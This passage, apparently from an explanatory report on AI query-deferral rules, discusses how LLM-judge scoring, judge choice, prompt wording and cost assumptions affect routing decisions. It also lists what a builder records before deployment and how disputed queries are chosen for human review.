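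Part of the problem was that a length limit cut off 65% of the MMLU answers, and the judge tended to mark those down even when the model chose the right letter. The letter check skipped answers with no readable letter. These were more common for the small model, so the true gain on MMLU may be larger than 28.9 points. Garg and Sagtani recommend reporting how often two scorers disagree, but they give no figures for which individual queries would be deferred under one scorer and not the other.

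None of these studies measured the overlap for deferral to people. A firm that uses human advisers has to run the comparison on its own queries.

### What to record before deployment

A deferral rule will outlast the memory of why its threshold is 0.20, so the builder should write down:

- The quality scale, including any pass mark, blockers and the way of combining experts' votes.
- The judge's exact version, its full prompt and the corrections applied to its scores. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 41.7% of the statements it checked, GPT-5.4 passed 53.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 63.5%. The prompt matters as well. In *Fast Models, Slow Evidence* (2026), asking a judge to be lenient instead of strict flipped 32 of 114 labels, though these were all items that two models had got wrong.
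- The prices of a full-quality answer, an adviser's time, a customer's wait and a severe error, with the date and whoever approved them. Midway through the RouteNLP trial, a cheaper model replaced GPT-4-Turbo for classification, and the ratio between the highest and lowest prices fell from 800 to about 200.
- The range of prices tested, and where the decisions change, such as at $26.67 and $80 for a full-quality answer in the five-query example.
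- The types of query on which reasonable definitions disagree, how many arrive each month and how much each mistake costs.

Different people should settle the disagreements in that last item. For B, blind human grading can show whether the judge favours model-written text. For C, an account manager has to say what the customer is worth. For D, someone has to find out whether customers can use an answer that scores 0.75, perhaps by checking how many of them come back.

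When the dispute is about quality, people can compare the two answers without knowing where each one came from, as they do on the platform run by Lai and colleagues.

If there are too many disputed queries to review, the builder has to choose among them. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, picking the queries with the smallest score differences worked poorly. Picking those on which repeated judgments disagreed worked better, but captured only 26% of the benefit of choosing perfectly. The builder should therefore start with the types of query where the most money is at stake and use repeated judgments only to choose within each type.
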